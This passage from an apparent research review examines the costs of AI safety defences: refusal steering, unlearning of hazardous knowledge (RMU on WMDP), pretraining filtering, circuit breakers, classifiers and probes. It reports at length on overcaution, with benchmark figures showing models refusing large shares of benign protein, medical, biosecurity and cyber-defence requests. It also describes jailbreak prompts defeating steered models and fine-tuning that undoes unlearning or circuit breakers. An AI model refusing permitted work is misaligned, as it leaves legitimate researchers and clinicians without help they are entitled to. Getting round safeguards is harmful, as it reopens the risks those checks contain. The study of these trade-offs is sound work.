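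The most selective method calculates one direction for mistaken refusals, from harmless prompts that sound harmful, and another for justified refusals, from truly harmful prompts. The method removes whatever the first direction shares with the second, then applies what remains. On an 8B Llama model, this raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that the model answered from 43% to 100%. The MMLU score fell by one point, and the share of safe replies to plain harmful requests fell only from 97% to 94%.

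The methods made replies less safe when Goyal and Daumé placed a jailbreak prompt before the same harmful requests. The share of safe replies fell from 55% to 30%, and all five methods reduced it on all four models, by 5 to 30 points. One method also cut a 7B Qwen model's MMLU score from 62% to 33%, though the others left it nearly intact.

Steering the model this way removed much of its resistance to jailbreaks, so the steered and unsteered models can't be compared as if they were equally robust. A developer who tested the steered model only on plain harmful requests would miss this and see over-refusal disappear with almost no loss of safety. The result also suggests that the activations behind mistaken refusals overlap with those that help a model resist disguised requests, even after the method has removed the part that mistaken refusals share with refusals of plain harmful requests.

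## Removing hazardous knowledge and the loss in neighbouring subjects

Refusal training and steering are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help that it is still capable of giving. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that a successful jailbreak cannot extract it. A model that has unlearned dangerous virology may answer a student's benign question about viruses incorrectly instead of refusing it.

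### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. The test has 3,668 expert-written, four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They cover knowledge a weapon-maker would need along the way, such as how to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. The team chose mostly offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, would hurt legitimate users.

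The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model on two kinds of text. The hazardous text consists of the biology papers behind the test questions and hacking material from GitHub. The ordinary text consists of Wikipedia articles. If a is the original model's activation on a token, a′ is the activation of the model in training, and u is a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed throughout, then

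forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of |a′ − c·u|²

retain loss = average over ordinary tokens of |a′ − a|²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Suppose activations have two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with the activation (4, −3) has a forget loss of 2² + 11² = 125, and training lowers it by moving the activation towards (6, 8). If an ordinary token drifts from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the retain loss is 1. The team multiplied the retain loss by an α between 350 and 1,600, so even this small drift adds at least 350 to the total loss.

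A circuit breaker stops pushing an activation once it is at right angles to the original, whereas RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards one point. That point is usually much further from zero than normal activations. Li and colleagues found that this length matters more than the direction, probably because later layers can't process such large activations. The right length varies between models, and the team set c, which controls it, to 6.5 for one model and 300 for two others. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant that sets the length in proportion to that of the original activation.

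The side effects probably depended most on the choice of ordinary text. Li and colleagues had also collected general biology papers and general programming text, which would have protected the subjects closest to the hazardous ones. They didn't use either, because RMU worked better when the ordinary text was clearly different from the hazardous text and the model couldn't relearn from it the knowledge being removed. As a result, little in the training kept the model's activations on introductory virology from changing.

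### Large losses inside a small average

The team applied RMU to three open chat models from 2023, removing biological and cybersecurity knowledge together. They left chemistry alone because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general skill. The table gives scores before and after removal. MT-Bench is scored out of ten. The other scores are percentages, and guessing would score 25%.

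| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
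| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell almost to the level of random guessing, while the overall MMLU score fell by no more than two points. Three older unlearning methods did far worse on Zephyr. One of them, LLMU, cut MMLU to 44.7 and MT-Bench to 1.00, yet the model still answered 59.5% of the hazardous biology questions correctly.

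RMU damaged some subjects much more than others. Zephyr's virology score fell to the level of guessing, and Yi's fell slightly below it. Of the part of its scores above the 25% expected from guessing, Zephyr kept 3% in virology, 50% in computer security and 89% in college biology. The virology and security questions come from a general academic test, so much of what the models lost was ordinary coursework. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much and suggest that later methods use the biology and programming texts they had set aside.

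If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, Zephyr's one-point fall in the average equals a total loss of 57 points across the subjects. Zephyr lost 26.5 points in virology, 20 in computer security, 4.9 in college biology and 1 in college computer science, or 52.4 in total. These four subjects account for nearly the whole fall, and the other 53 hardly changed on average. Yi's average fell by two points, and about 30 points of its total loss came from the other 53 subjects, or roughly half a point each, so RMU may also have slightly reduced Yi's general skill.

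Pooling all the questions makes the average even less sensitive, because subjects with few questions then count for less. *ICCU* (2026), which introduces a newer unlearning method, checks for collateral damage this way, using roughly 14,000 questions. In a pool that size, a subject with 100 questions could fall from 65% to 45% and lower the overall score by only 0.14 points.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that redirects activations while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 26.47 and MMLU from 58.90 to 58.05. If all MMLU subjects count equally, that 0.85-point fall could include a 48-point loss in one subject. Without the computer security score, these results don't show that the method is any more precise than RMU.

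A very low score on the hazardous questions can itself be a sign of damage. The researchers behind *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) read 128 of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them tested harmless knowledge. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it then guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and did as well as before on the other 20, it would score

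(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%.

A hazardous score below the floor suggests that the model has lost harmless knowledge too. The same calculation for the Zephyr model with redirected activations gives a floor of about 28%, slightly above its score of 26.47%. The difference is too small to prove anything, especially since the floor is based on 128 questions. But once a method is near the floor, further falls in the hazardous score are no longer a clear improvement.

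### Whether the model is ignorant or disrupted

A model that had never learned virology should guess about evenly among the four options. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that a model modified with RMU chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% for the original model. This looks more like a disrupted ability to answer than a lack of knowledge.

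*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A model with no knowledge of the subject but good test-taking habits could therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. The three RMU models scored between 31% and 34%, so RMU probably disrupted both their knowledge and their ability to use such shortcuts.

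Li and colleagues' own attack on the Yi model gives an example of disrupted free text. They asked the model how to make influenza more virulent and ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make it comply. The original model complied within 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, the unlearned model was still producing little except the word "More" over and over. This output is obviously not an answer, but the subject tests record only which letter a model picks, so they can't show whether a student with an ordinary virology question would get gibberish or a plausible mistake.

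### How far the damage spreads

MMLU has only a few subjects near bioweapons, so it gives a coarse picture of the damage. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured it at many distances from the target. They had a language model identify the topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics, and retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each one. The language model then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961 questions. The ripple effect at a given distance is

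average of (original model's accuracy − unlearned model's accuracy) over all topics at that distance.

For influenza B, the ten nearest articles include other influenza viruses. Articles ranked between 50 and 100 include the rhinovirus, which causes colds, and those between 250 and 500 include herd immunity and DNA sequencing. Beyond about 500, the articles are mostly unrelated. The distances are only rough, because a crowded subject such as influenza has many more close neighbours than an obscure one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could reliably tell a near topic from a far one, but not two far topics from each other.

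Rinberg and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU, RMU combined with latent adversarial training, and a circuit breaker. All eight lowered accuracy most on topics closest to the targeted knowledge. With most methods, accuracy recovered as topics became more distant, but GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. GradDiff trains the model to do badly on the hazardous text and well on the rest, and TAR trains it to withstand attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back. Earlier tests of the same methods with MMLU had found only minimal losses.

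RMU's curves were nearly the same on the other models tested, and so were those for ELM, a method that trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. This suggests that the pattern of damage depends mainly on the method. With RMU, accuracy kept falling as training went on, while with ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered. A developer who stops RMU as soon as the hazardous score is low enough should therefore do less damage to neighbouring subjects.

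Performance fell much less on the nearest topics than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues see this as a weakness, since it suggests that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying ideas. It is mildly good news for benign users, but the nearest topics aren't all benign. For example, the closest article to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about turning anthrax into a weapon, which a developer would want the model to forget. The losses on topics such as herd immunity are clearer evidence of harm to ordinary users.

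The benchmark may exaggerate some losses because its correct answers are unevenly distributed, with 44.1% at C, 37.6% at B and only 10.2% at A. The team says this doesn't affect comparisons between the original and unlearned models because both answer the same questions, but that is true only if unlearning doesn't change which letters a model prefers. If RMU made Llama favour A, as it did with the model in the sparse autoencoder experiment, Llama's score would drop even on topics it still understood.

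### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Developers can also keep hazardous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a final stage richer in scientific text. A weaker version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a trained classifier, which removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of the documents flagged in that stage as harmless.

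The team compared filtering with circuit breakers, and with circuit breakers combined with latent adversarial training, applied to the unfiltered model. Both approaches had similarly small effects on general skill. Circuit breakers lowered the score more on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, while filtering lowered it more when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. This fits the earlier evidence about shortcuts. A filtered model lacks the hazardous knowledge but keeps its other abilities, so it can still eliminate unlikely options, and it has fewer chances to do so when it sees each answer alone.

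O'Brien and colleagues checked whether filtering damaged related knowledge by testing high-school and college biology separately from MMLU's 53 non-biology subjects. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap heavily with the hazardous questions. Leaving them out makes the test of benign biology easier to pass, since Zephyr lost only 4.9 points in college biology under RMU but 26.5 in virology. A filtered model could have lost introductory virology knowledge without a drop in either score.

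Filtering and circuit breaking differed most when the user supplied the missing information. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the tested models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breakers, including those that were also filtered, often failed even though the abstract contained the answer. The questions concerned biological threats, so these failures were intended. The mechanism could still affect a vaccine researcher who pastes in a paper and asks for an explanation, because a circuit breaker reacts to the activations a text produces, wherever the text came from.

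The loss from filtering can still be severe for users who need the filtered subject. The makers of ESM3-open, a model trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, filtered viral material out of its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. Researchers who study how a virus might escape a vaccine need those predictions.

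Filtering parts of documents rather than whole ones might reduce the loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested two ways to do this, both using a classifier that labels individual tokens. One method keeps the unwanted tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. This keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the unwanted subject from context. The other method replaces the tokens with a placeholder, which prevents that learning but leaves gaps in the harmless text.

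### A wrong answer compared with a refusal

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so the model in *Mark, Don't Erase* could answer many virology questions again after a change in its training.

Suppose a student asks the original Zephyr 100 of the MMLU virology questions. It gets about 52 right and 48 wrong. After RMU, it gets about 26 right and 74 wrong. If refusal training instead made the original model refuse half the questions at random, it would also get about 26 right, but it would give the student only about 24 wrong answers, 50 fewer than the RMU model.

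A biologist would notice a refusal or gibberish at once and could look the answer up elsewhere. A fluent but wrong answer might go unnoticed until it conflicted with a textbook or an experiment, and newcomers to the field would be the least likely to catch it. Developers can count refusals in their logs, but they need an answer key to find wrong answers.

Refusals are also easier to fix. The user can rephrase the question or explain its purpose, and the developer can add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, at some risk of weakening the defence. If a model was trained on filtered data, the user can supply the missing facts in the prompt, but with RMU or a circuit breaker, that text may itself trigger the disruption.

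Developers can restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, but the hazardous part tends to come back too. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned it on the hacking material, its score on the hazardous cybersecurity questions recovered. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia text made the defence ineffective, so a company that adapted such a model to its own documents could undo the protection by accident. The same fine-tuning did not restore hazardous knowledge in models trained on filtered data, which also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology text. If filtering had removed too much virology, a developer would therefore need a great deal of further training to restore it.

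Li and colleagues suggest keeping both models to avoid the repair. Ordinary users would get the unlearned model, while approved virologists and security professionals would get the original under strict rules. The developer would have to verify who they are, and a student who wanted help with introductory virology would probably not qualify.

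## False refusals in legitimate biology, medicine and security work

The experiments so far mostly used open models that researchers could retrain. Many biologists, doctors and security staff rely on commercial models instead, and outsiders can only send these models requests and count the refusals. Several teams did this in 2026 with requests from legitimate professional work. Refusal rates ranged from zero to almost 100%, depending on the model and the subject.

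### The same protein task with three targets

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests about protein research, in 47 groups of three. The requests in each group set the same task and differ only in the target protein, so a difference in refusals within a group should come from how the model treats the target.

In one group, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is EGFR, a human protein, in the benign version; a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version; and a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus* in the dual-use version. The team assigned these tiers by fixed rules. Benign targets are human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Borderline targets come from organisms that need a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. Dual-use targets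 are toxins, or come from organisms that need the highest containment or that US law restricts as potential weapons.

Each model received every request five times, with a one-line system prompt that described the model as a computational biology research assistant. Three language models judged the replies. A reply that avoided the request or answered a narrower one counted as a refusal.

A separate set of 15 requests asked for practical help to increase a harmful property, with no medical or defensive purpose. The team reasoned that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of these, and eight models did. Claude Opus 4.8 later became the ninth to meet that threshold, on the *RefusalBench* leaderboard maintained by the team's company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. The team tested this model with two of the three judges replaced, so its figures are less comparable. The table covers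 all nine.

| Model | Benign refused (%) | Borderline refused (%) | Dual-use refused (%) | J, dual-use | J, clearly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
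| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | 93 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All nine models reliably refuse clearly dangerous requests, yet they refuse between 3% and 91% of benign ones. The last two columns measure how well a model tells the two apart, using a statistic called Youden's J:

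J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of benign requests refused

J is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing, and a perfect score is 1. The refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish refusals of dual-use requests from refusals of benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all requests, more than any other model, but it refused benign ones almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of the original 19 models by refusal rate and first by J.

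The score depends on which requests count as dangerous. The paper mainly uses the dual-use tier, while the leaderboard uses the 15 clearly dangerous requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 on the dual-use version and 0.92 on the leaderboard version. Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use version because it is harder and, in their view, more relevant to biosecurity. But the dual-use requests still have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds a bacterial toxin might become a treatment for it. The dual-use version therefore rewards some refusals that hurt legitimate users, so the leaderboard version is a better measure of the effect on them, although it covers only the most blatant requests.

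Gemini also gave partial answers to 64.3% of the dual-use requests. The team didn't analyse the content of these answers, so they could be sensible general explanations, like those that safe-completion training encourages, or dangerous instructions with a warning attached.

How often Claude refused benign requests depended heavily on the task. The four Claude models in the original test refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure, 83.6% of those to design an enzyme, and all three requests to make a protein more stable. All the requests concerned human proteins with no biosecurity flag, so the names of pathogens can't have caused the refusals.

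Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.6. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so the extra refusals brought no gain in this test. However, the test didn't include jailbreaks, and the stricter behaviour may have made the model harder to attack.

### Routine biology and biosecurity work

Other tests had AI agents carry out longer tasks with software tools. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) combines 61 routine tasks with 46 invented scenarios that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden hazards.

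In nearly every combination, agents refused routine work more often than hidden hazards, which would give a negative J. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary by the company behind the test, attributes this to wording. Experts adapted the routine tasks from published research, which is full of words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", but avoided such words when writing the hidden hazards. The comparison may therefore understate how well the models recognise more obvious threats, but the refusals of routine work still hinder legitimate users.

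False refusals can also hinder people trying to make biology safer. *BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 benign sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins, the kind of sequence a screener most needs to examine. Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused none.

Refusals also make it harder to measure what models know. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of its tests of human pathology and molecular biology, but did very well on the questions they answered.

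These figures can all go out of date even if the model's name doesn't change. LatchBio retested Grok 4.6 and found that the version then in service balanced routine work against hidden hazards much better than the versions it had tested earlier.

### Medical questions

Safeguards against biological weapons can also block medical users. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight sets of questions. They recorded refusals separately from wrong answers, and Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions in six of the sets.

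| Test | Content | Refused by Fable 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, with images | Specialist clinical cases | 8.0 |
| MedXpertQA, text only | Specialist board examinations | 12.4 |
| MedQA | US medical licensing examination | 17.4 |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 20.0 |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5 |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4 |

The older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on the three text examinations in the table (MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA) and none of the RareBench cases.

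The refused questions weren't unusually hard. Fable 5 got no credit for 258 MedQA questions, mostly because it refused them, and all three of the other models answered the same 215 of those correctly. Fable 5 scored 79.7% with refusals counted as errors, but 96.6% on the questions it answered. The first figure alone would suggest that the newer model knew less medicine than its predecessors.

The examination's basic science questions, on subjects such as anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, accounted for about 92% of the MedQA refusals but 45% of the answered questions. A medical student revising how a drug binds to its receptor would therefore be more likely to be refused than a doctor asking how to treat a patient.

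On RareBench, the model received a list of symptoms and had to suggest diagnoses. It refused cases of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder of metabolism, and of similar childhood conditions. It answered two of the three cases of Marfan syndrome, which affects connective tissue, and refused the other.

The original prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system. When the researchers removed this description and resubmitted the refused cases, the model still refused 90.7% of them. The refusal rate was 99.7% in a group dominated by metabolic disorders and 48.8% in a smaller group. The paper attributes these two rates to the original prompt, but the case counts add up only if the rates come from the second attempt.

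Some models rarely refuse medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which tested models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-4o, an older model, refused 0.44% of the time overall but 2% in Zulu. *HealMed* counted only explicit refusals that gave no information, so these rates exclude vague answers.

Anthropic says its biology and chemistry safeguards for Fable 5 target dual-use content, such as predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, and that they affect under 5% of sessions on average. Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell whether these safeguards caused the refusals they saw. If they did, both sets of figures could still be right, since most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

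### Cyber defence

Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, because defenders have to understand an attack to stop it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. A model with a strong emphasis on safety refused 19.5%, a frontier model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%.

Requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for similar requests without them. Stating that the work was authorised didn't remove the difference. These words resemble the false cues that Xue and colleagues found in refusal training.

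However, suspicious words explain only a small share of the refusals. Given the two rates, the 12.2% average implies that only about 5% of requests contained such words, and these requests would account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. About seven in eight refusals must have had another cause, so a defender who avoided suspicious words would still run into most of them. The test also included no requests from attackers, so it doesn't show whether the stricter models were better at stopping misuse.

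### Probes and classifiers in deployed models

Developers now often add classifiers that monitor conversations. Some are separate models that read the text. Others are activation probes, like the one Zou and colleagues tried in 2024, which take very little compute to run because they read activations the main model has already computed. Either kind can stop the answer, trigger a check that uses more compute, or pass the request to another model.

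*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes text classifiers that Anthropic trained on examples based on written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. An experienced chemist would therefore get far more false refusals than a beginner. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, which suggests that some of them came from the classifiers' limited ability to interpret chemistry.

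A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested probes alone and in combination with text classifiers. It set each system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then compared how well the systems resisted attacks. The best probe did nearly as well as the separate text classifiers, and combining the two gave better protection at a lower running cost.

Combining a probe with a text classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and the system refuses only when both flag the same one. It would then wrongly refuse 0.01% of harmless conversations if their mistakes are unrelated, and 1% if their mistakes are always the same. Real systems fall between these extremes. Requiring both to agree also lets some harmful requests through.

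The team chose the 0.1% rate for ordinary conversation. The gap between MMLU and GPQA suggests that a system meeting this rate could still refuse a large share of graduate-level chemistry questions.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google, 2026) measures false positives separately on short prompts that tend to trigger false alarms, on short and multi-turn examples that are hard to distinguish from attacks, and on long samples of ordinary traffic. Google keeps the long samples out of training to test whether a probe trained on short texts also works on long ones. A probe that checks every token has many more chances to make a mistake in a long text.

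### Passing a request to another model

Instead of refusing a flagged request, a developer can send it to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's documentation, requests that trigger Fable 5's safeguards go to Opus 4.8. But in all 1,945 refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded, Anthropic's API still listed Fable 5 as the model that had responded. The fallback may work only in some of Anthropic's products, or the refusals may have come from another safeguard.

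A working fallback to Opus 4.8 would have removed most of the loss on MedQA. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of MedQA correctly, so if it had done as well on the 222 refused questions, the combined score would have been about 96% instead of 79.7%. The remaining loss would have been larger on specialist cases with images, where Opus 4.8 scored 62.3% and Fable 5 scored 80.2% on the questions it answered. A protein designer might gain little from the fallback, because Opus 4.8 refused 57% of RefusalBench's benign requests.

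Developers can also route requests among a larger pool of models. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that such routing gave little extra safety over always using one well-chosen model, when tested on kinds of request that hadn't informed the choice. The least harmful of the 44 models also refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, so a harmless request that was flagged as suspicious and sent to that model could still be refused.

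### Which safeguard caused the refusal

A user of a frontier model may get a refusal because training taught the model to refuse, because a text classifier blocked the request, or because a probe reading the model's activations stopped the answer. Most tests count these together. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology agents, counts errors from the provider's filter the same way as the agent's own refusals. RefusalBench also records a filter's block as a direct refusal, so its figures can't show whether refusal training or activation-reading safeguards harm benign users more.

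Weidener and colleagues found signs that filters matter. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals came with the same reason, and in a follow-up test most were blocks by the filter. When the team tried four other system prompts, the refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 points, while those of three models from other developers varied by 27 to 87 points. They conclude that their results describe Anthropic's whole service and can't be attributed to the model's weights alone.

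Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counted blocks by the classifier separately from refusals that Claude Opus 5 wrote itself, using the provider's interface, which reports why a reply stopped. The table gives the share of prompts in each group, and the last column is their sum.

| Test | Blocked by the classifier (%) | Refused by the model (%) | Total (%) |
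|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| PHTest, harmless prompts | 3.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| EvoRefuse | 10.1 | 2.2 | 12.3 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17.4 | 6.2 | 23.6 |
| FalseReject | 13.0 | 15.7 | 28.7 |
| HarmBench, harmful prompts | 34.6 | 59.7 | 94.3 |

The classifier made about three-quarters of the refusals on the hard subset of OR-Bench, but the model wrote more than half of them on FalseReject, so the balance depends on the prompts. Filters are not the only cause of high over-refusal, since the smaller Haiku 4.5 had no classifier blocks and still refused 32.8% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, more than Opus 5 did with classifier and model refusals combined.

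LatchBio measured refusals from the same two layers separately for GPT-5.5 on routine biology tasks. The provider's filter blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model itself refused 4%. When the researchers asked the model to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it, the filter again blocked 40%, and the model rejected another 20%.

These counts show which layer acted first, but not how many refusals would disappear without the filter, because a model might have refused some of the blocked requests itself. Without its classifier, Opus 5 would refuse between 6.2% and 23.6% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, if its replies to the other prompts stayed the same.

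Neither count distinguishes probes from text classifiers, because users see both as a block by the provider. The counts show that filters outside refusal training can cause most false refusals, but not whether reading activations is better or worse for benign users than reading text. A developer could find out by testing one model with each safeguard switched on alone, with thresholds set to give the same attack success rate. Outsiders can't do this because they don't control the safeguards.

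## Whether the cost grows with model capability

Most of the experiments so far used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while the leading commercial models are far more capable. If a defence's burden on benign users grows with capability, these experiments understate the burden for users of the strongest models, and if it shrinks, they overstate it. The results conflict, partly because both burden and capability can grow in more than one sense.

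### Points, shares and the value of lost work

A defence can make a stronger model lose more points on a test, a larger share of its ability, or more valuable work. Suppose a small model solves 40 of 100 tasks and a large one solves 80, and after the same defence they solve 30 and 68. The large model has lost more points (12 against 10) but a smaller share of its ability (15% against 25%). If each task the small model lost would take a person ten minutes, and each task the large model lost would take two hours, the defence has removed 100 minutes of useful work from the small model and 24 hours from the large one.

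On a multiple-choice test, the share of performance lost should be calculated after subtracting the score expected from guessing. A model that falls from 40% to 25% on four-option questions does no better than guessing, so it has lost all of its measured ability, although its score has fallen by less than half.

Capability can mean parameter count, extra training in reasoning, or a later generation of models from the same developer. Developers usually change all of these together, so only controlled experiments can separate their effects. The results of those experiments are test scores and refusal rates, which don't measure the value of the work users lose.

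### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use that term for the drop in a reasoning model's problem-solving after safety training. They studied three reasoning models that other teams had built from the same chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, so the three are the same size and differ mainly in their reasoning training.

The team fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions, using two versions of the data. In DirectRefusal, every question has the same short piece of thinking and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the thinking is long and comes from a larger DeepSeek model. Neither version contained harmless questions.

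The table shows the results for s1.1-32B. AIME24 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MATH500 has 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that a classifier judged the model to have answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Mean (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
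|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the mean reasoning score fell by 31 points, to below that of the original chat model. On AIME24, the reasoning model solved 12 problems before the safety training and 4 after it. SafeChain lowered the mean score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three.

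The other two models also lost points. On GPQA, the share column counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | Before safety training (%) | With DirectRefusal (%) | Points lost | Share of ability lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 23.2 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 15.2 | 50 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.9 | 14.6 | 60 |

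Models that started with higher scores lost more points, but not always a larger share of their score, and three models are too few to establish a trend. In every case DirectRefusal removed at least as many points as reasoning training had added. SafeChain did worst on LIMO-32B, where the GPQA score fell by 8 points and the share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These figures probably overstate how much careful refusal training would reduce a model's performance, because the team did not include mathematics or other ordinary tasks in the training. The measure of harm is also strict. One test question asks for "the f word in Spanish", which a language learner might reasonably want to know. The original s1.1-32B answered correctly, and the team counted this as a safety failure. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong, so the training had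 reduced its skill without teaching it to refuse.

### Rewriting the safety data in the model's own style

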